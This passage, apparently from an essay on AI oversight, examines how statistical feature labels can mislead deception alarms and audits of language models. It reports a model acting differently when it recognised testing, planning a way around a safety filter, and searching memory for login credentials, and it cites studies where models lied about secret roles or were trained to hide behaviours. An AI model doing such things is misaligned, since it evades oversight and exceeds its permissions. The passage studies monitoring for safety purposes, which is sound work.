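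Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised when it was being tested. Some form of this awareness appeared in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in simulated audits and in about 0.3 percent of roughly 2,700 turns from ordinary internal use. If the two rates had been the same, the researchers would have learned little about the tests from the descriptions.

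### From a concept to a feature

To set an alarm, an overseer starts with a concept and looks for a feature that detects it, which is the reverse of labelling. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, treats this search as a separate task and argues that it matters more than labelling when the aim is to remove something from a model. PMI ranks features in this search by the share of their activity that fits the concept.

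For an alarm, this is the share of alarms that are genuine. PMI ignores the share of cases that the alarm catches. (For labels, these two quantities are recall and precision, in that order. Engineers usually name them the other way round for alarms.)

Suppose the concept is drug dosages, which is true of 1,200 excerpts in the million, and the overseer has to choose between two features.

| Feature | Active on | Of these, about drug dosages | PMI in bits | Cases missed |
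|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example feature | 1,000 | 800 | 9.38 | 33% |
| A feature that is seldom active | 10 | 10 | 9.70 | 99.2% |

PMI scores the rarely active feature higher. An alarm based on that feature would never be false, but it would miss 1,190 of the 1,200 cases. An overseer who saw only the high score and the lack of false alarms could easily take the absence of an alarm to mean that the model wasn't discussing doses.

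Ten matches out of ten can't be a coincidence here, so this feature is related to the concept. But of 5,000 unrelated features that were active only once, about six would match the concept by chance and share first place with the feature in the table.

A score that counts the cases caught would avoid both problems. Baker finds features for objects in an image generator by calculating a feature's share of all activation where the object appears and subtracting its share where other objects appear. A feature that is seldom active has a small share everywhere, so it can't score well. If we treat activity as yes or no and leave out the normalisation, the example feature scores about 80 times as high as the one that is active on ten excerpts.

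Baker also allows a group of features, which can cover a concept that is spread over many narrow ones. The method takes the smallest group of top-ranked features, up to 64, that gives a simple classifier 95 percent of the accuracy it gets from all the features, measured on images it wasn't trained on. Baker treats accuracy as only a rough guide, and tests the chosen features by using them to remove the object from some images and insert it into others.

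There is direct evidence that labels are a poor way to find features. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 Neuronpedia labels for features of two Gemma models and had another language model write texts with and without the concept each label described. They then measured how reliably the labelled feature was more active on texts with the concept. The average score was 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated 144 example texts, the average on new texts rose to 0.917.

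Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the labels, which they say often describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. However, a classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, reached 0.914, which weakens the comparison. The wording of the synthetic texts evidently contained clues, which the chosen features may also have picked up. Still, an overseer who can collect a hundred or so examples of a concept should probably search with those instead of with the labels.

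A small experiment suggests that labels can also mislead overseers looking for deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a game where lying about a secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. For Gemma 2, they looked up features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Most of these, including "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

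DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models. The result has two possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, or they may correctly describe features that respond to text about deception and need not be active when a model deceives. An alarm based on these features would fail in either case, but better labels would help only if the current ones are wrong.

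### Can people catch the errors?

One defence of imperfect labels is that nobody should rely on them alone, and that a person checks each label against examples before drawing a conclusion. The hand inspection in MILAN's face audit and the final review of transcripts at Anthropic both worked this way. A second method can also correct the impression a label gives. In one transcript, features for secrecy and policy violations were active as Claude Mythos Preview planned a way around a safety filter, which then blocked the attempt. Written explanations of its activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the attempt to evade a check, not a belief that evading it was wrong.

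If somebody chose the label "insulin dosages" after reading the 15 strongest examples, rereading them will only confirm it. A random sample of active excerpts is a much better test. In a sample of ten, only about one excerpt would be about insulin doses, so the reader would see that the label was too narrow. The surname would almost certainly not appear in any of them.

The same ten excerpts would not expose "medicine", because there is a 60 percent chance that all ten are medical. To find this error, the reader has to start from the label, take ten random medical excerpts and check whether they activate the feature. There is a 92 percent chance that at most one will. Twenty excerpts, ten chosen each way, are enough to catch all three bad labels most of the time.

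Overseers can discard false leads when they follow them up, but no check can help with a feature they never look at, such as the face neuron labelled "people" or the dosage feature that a search for "painkiller" missed. A bias that hides features is therefore more dangerous in an audit than one that produces false alarms, though false alarms are easier to notice.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether information about features helps an AI agent investigate language models. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts. One tool gave it the most active sparse autoencoder features on 50 general prompts, after a language model had removed positions where the features had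 no common theme. This tool helped little on any type of model. The best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes neglected their tools, had trouble separating signal from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. Wrong labels could contribute to the trouble with noise, but the experiment didn't vary label quality. The filter for common themes would not remove wrong labels, because several labels can agree and all be wrong. People may do better or worse than the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. To measure the harm directly, an experiment could give one group of auditors correct labels and another group labels that are too narrow, too broad or coincidental, then count each group's false conclusions.

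### What causal tests can show

Another defence is that interventions will expose a wrong label. If a feature represents deception, suppressing it should make the model more honest. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this with more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, which suggests that the intervention method worked and the deception features were the wrong ones to change.

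The effect of an intervention can be hard to predict even when the feature's label is good. Anthropic studied a feature for unsafe and risky code in a transcript where Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Suppressing the feature made the model less likely to search, because it no longer considered doing so. Strengthening the feature also made it less likely to search, because it now refused the task as unsafe. An auditor who ran only the second test, expecting a feature for unsafe code to produce unsafe behaviour, could have rejected a reasonable label.

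*AxBench* provides broader evidence that better detection does not always bring better control. Features chosen from examples were much better detectors than those chosen by label, but no better for steering, where they scored 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.165 for those chosen by label.

Changing the input is a more direct test of a label that describes what activates a feature. To test "insulin dosages", we could replace insulin with morphine in the active excerpts and keep everything else the same. If the feature usually stays active, the label is too narrow. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) injects particular tokens into text and measures the response of features that seem to track reasoning. These features had already passed strict statistical filters, including a Bonferroni correction. Ranking them by a different association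 measure gave very similar results in the injection test, so we still need to change the input even if we choose a better measure.

### When errors average out

A few wrong labels may do little harm when a use depends on a group of features. In another experiment in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. The classifier learned to rely on the writing, so it did badly on test pictures with random class names. Of its 1,024 neurons, 300 had MILAN labels related to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the test pictures from 58.8 to 63.7 percent, while choosing neurons to delete without the labels gained less than one percentage point. Some of the 300 labels could have been wrong without affecting this result, because the researchers deleted neurons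 starting with those that contributed least to accuracy on ordinary pictures, and measured the outcome.

Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If half of the labels are too narrow and half too broad, an estimate of how much of a network deals with medicine might be about right. If PMI makes nearly all of them too narrow, the estimate will be too low however many features it covers. In the face audit, examining more neurons would not have corrected a tendency to miss more neurons in the blurred models.

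Features can also share a labeling error, because one unusual excerpt can give the same coincidental label to every feature active on it, as with the 80 features in the surname example. An overseer who later saw several of these features active together would seem to have several independent pieces of evidence, but all of it would come from that one excerpt.

### Measurements and inferences

The counts for the four labels are invented, and the errors follow from them by arithmetic. The example shows what an overseer would get wrong with such a label, but not how common such labels are in practice. The audits by Anthropic and by Wu and Che did not choose labels by PMI, so their results can't establish this either.

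The best measurements of label accuracy concern labels that language models wrote. In *AxBench*, features detected the concepts in their labels only moderately well, and in the audit by Huang and colleagues, even highly rated GPT-4 descriptions of neurons often failed to predict activity. These results show that serious errors are common in automatic labels, but not that any one statistical bias caused them. MILAN's audit used weighted PMI, but it did not count the face neurons that its word search missed. The claim that biased scores lead to mistaken audits therefore rests on argument, supported by tests of the scores themselves.

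Measurement is even harder for the concepts that matter most to overseers, such as deception. To calculate how many cases of deception an alarm catches, we need a set of known cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the examples in earlier work may not be strategic deception. A model that says something false because it is confused or playing a role should perhaps not count. Until researchers agree on which cases count, a deception alarm's reported error rates will depend on whose examples were used to test it.

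### What to report with a label

A reader can detect most of these errors if the label comes with the evidence for it. Suppose a second million excerpts, from documents that played no part in choosing the label, happened to give the same counts as the first. A full entry for the example feature could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | "drug dosages" |
| Counts | 800 true and active; 400 true but not active; 200 active but not true; 998,600 neither |
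| Precision | 0.67 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.69) |
| Recall | 0.80 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.82) |
| Reference data | One million excerpts of web text, with the activation threshold |
| Candidate set | 20,000 labels |
| Score and runners-up | Normalised PMI 0.91; "insulin dosages" 0.73, "medicine" 0.55 |

An entry needs both precision and recall because they reveal different errors. A recall of 0.09 would reveal the problem with "insulin dosages", and a precision of 0.05 would reveal the problem with "medicine". The intervals show how much evidence there is, and they should account for excerpts from the same document.

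Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a label on separate data. A small sample is enough. For "drug dosages", 100 random active excerpts and 100 random excerpts on which the label is true would give intervals of about 0.71 to 0.87 for recall and 0.57 to 0.76 for precision. Testing 65,000 features this way would take 13 million judgements, but an auditor whose conclusions depend on 50 features needs only 10,000.

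The more candidates a search tests, the more luck could have contributed to its results. *VFUSE* (2026), a search for features associated with virulence in protein models, tested 12,288 features at once. At an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.05, about 614 would pass by chance if none were connected with virulence. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the reported features below 5 percent. For labels, a permutation test of the whole search also accounts for the number of candidates.

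Reporting the runners-up takes little extra work, since the program has already scored them, and it can help readers notice a badly chosen label. Under plain PMI, a reader of the example feature's entry would see that the surname scored only slightly higher than the next label, and that the next two labels were both about doses.

The reference data matter because an alarm's reliability depends on the text it monitors. In the million excerpts of web text, 80 percent of the example feature's activity is on text about drug doses. Suppose an overseer uses the feature to monitor a coding assistant, whose transcripts mention drug doses 100 times less often. A million excerpts from these transcripts will contain 12 about doses. If the feature responds to each kind of text as before, it will be active on 8 of those and on about 200 others, so fewer than 4 percent of its alarms will be genuine. The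 recall in the entry no longer applies, and the overseer has to measure it again on the coding transcripts.
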